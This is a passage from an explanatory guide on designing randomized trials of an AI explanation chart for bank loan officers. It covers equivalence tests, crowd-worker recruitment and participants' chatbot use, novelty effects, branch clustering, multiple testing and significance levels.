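In the first trial, the interval for the relabelled chart had an upper limit of +1 point, so it excluded a gain of 5 points. The bank would have had to drop the chart, but two corrections changed this result. The version with the note and curve meets the rule for keeping the chart.

A result of "no significant difference" is not enough reason to drop a tool, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. With 53 officers per group, a useless chart could easily give an interval from about −8 to +8 points. About 125 per group would narrow this to 5 points either way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter.

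The bank should not keep a chart that fails the trial just because officers are highly satisfied with it. It could replace the chart with a box in which officers enter new figures and see the new score, then test the box in the same way.

### What can make the results misleading

Many researchers recruit crowd workers, who are paid to do short tasks online. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that such studies capture only a general notion of how people make decisions with AI, and recommends also testing people who work in the field. A crowd worker may notice a confusing label but doesn't have a loan officer's lending targets or waiting customers. The bank could use crowd workers to compare early versions of the wording and save its officers for the main trial. A small bank with 30 officers can't run this trial, but it can watch ten of them use the chart.

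**Participants may ask a chatbot.** Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their work on Prolific, a popular website for recruiting study participants. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted ones. The share assisted by any chatbot may be higher, because the researchers did not see the workers' use of other chatbots. About half of the assisted submissions involved answers such as choices or ratings, so multiple-choice tests are also at risk. Workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies, and careful tests of explanations are often long and well paid.

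Chatbot use among survey participants can vary widely between recruitment websites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found signs of it in under 10 per cent of survey responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found none among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse, so they recommend recording keystrokes instead.

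Researchers should be careful about accusing individuals of using a chatbot, because writing style alone doesn't prove it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed chatbot-written answers, most often from the style. The bank can avoid much of the problem by supervising the session.

**New tools get extra attention.** Officers may study a new screen carefully because it is new or because someone is watching. The retest after four weeks helps, especially if officers take it during an ordinary working day. But by then, officers with the note may have explained it to colleagues without it, which would make the tool look less useful. The bank could prevent this by giving everyone in a branch the same screen. It would then need more officers, because those in the same branch tend to score alike. With ten officers per branch and a correlation of 0.05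 between their scores, the required sample would rise from 159 to about 231.

**The trial's results may not apply to other models.** Debt has a steady effect on this bank's scores, so officers can learn it from a few curves. They might do much worse with a model that penalises people for having no debts. The bank only needs to know about its own model, but it should repeat a shorter version of the trial after retraining it. A researcher making a claim about SHAP charts in general needs several datasets. Rawshan and colleagues used three in their CoAX experiment, on wines, incomes and types of forest.

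**Testing many outcomes produces false alarms.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups, which would require 48 tests to cover every combination. At the 5 per cent level, a tool with no effect would produce 2.4 significant results on average. The bank's main protection is to judge the chart by the one outcome it chose in advance and treat any other findings as ideas for the next trial.

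The same guidance recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about the effects of AI. For a comparison of two groups with 80 per cent power, this requires about 70 per cent more people than a 5 per cent level. A bank choosing between two versions of its own screen can reasonably stay at 5 per cent, because it can change the screen if it is wrong. Researchers who want other organisations to adopt a design have a stronger reason to use the stricter level.
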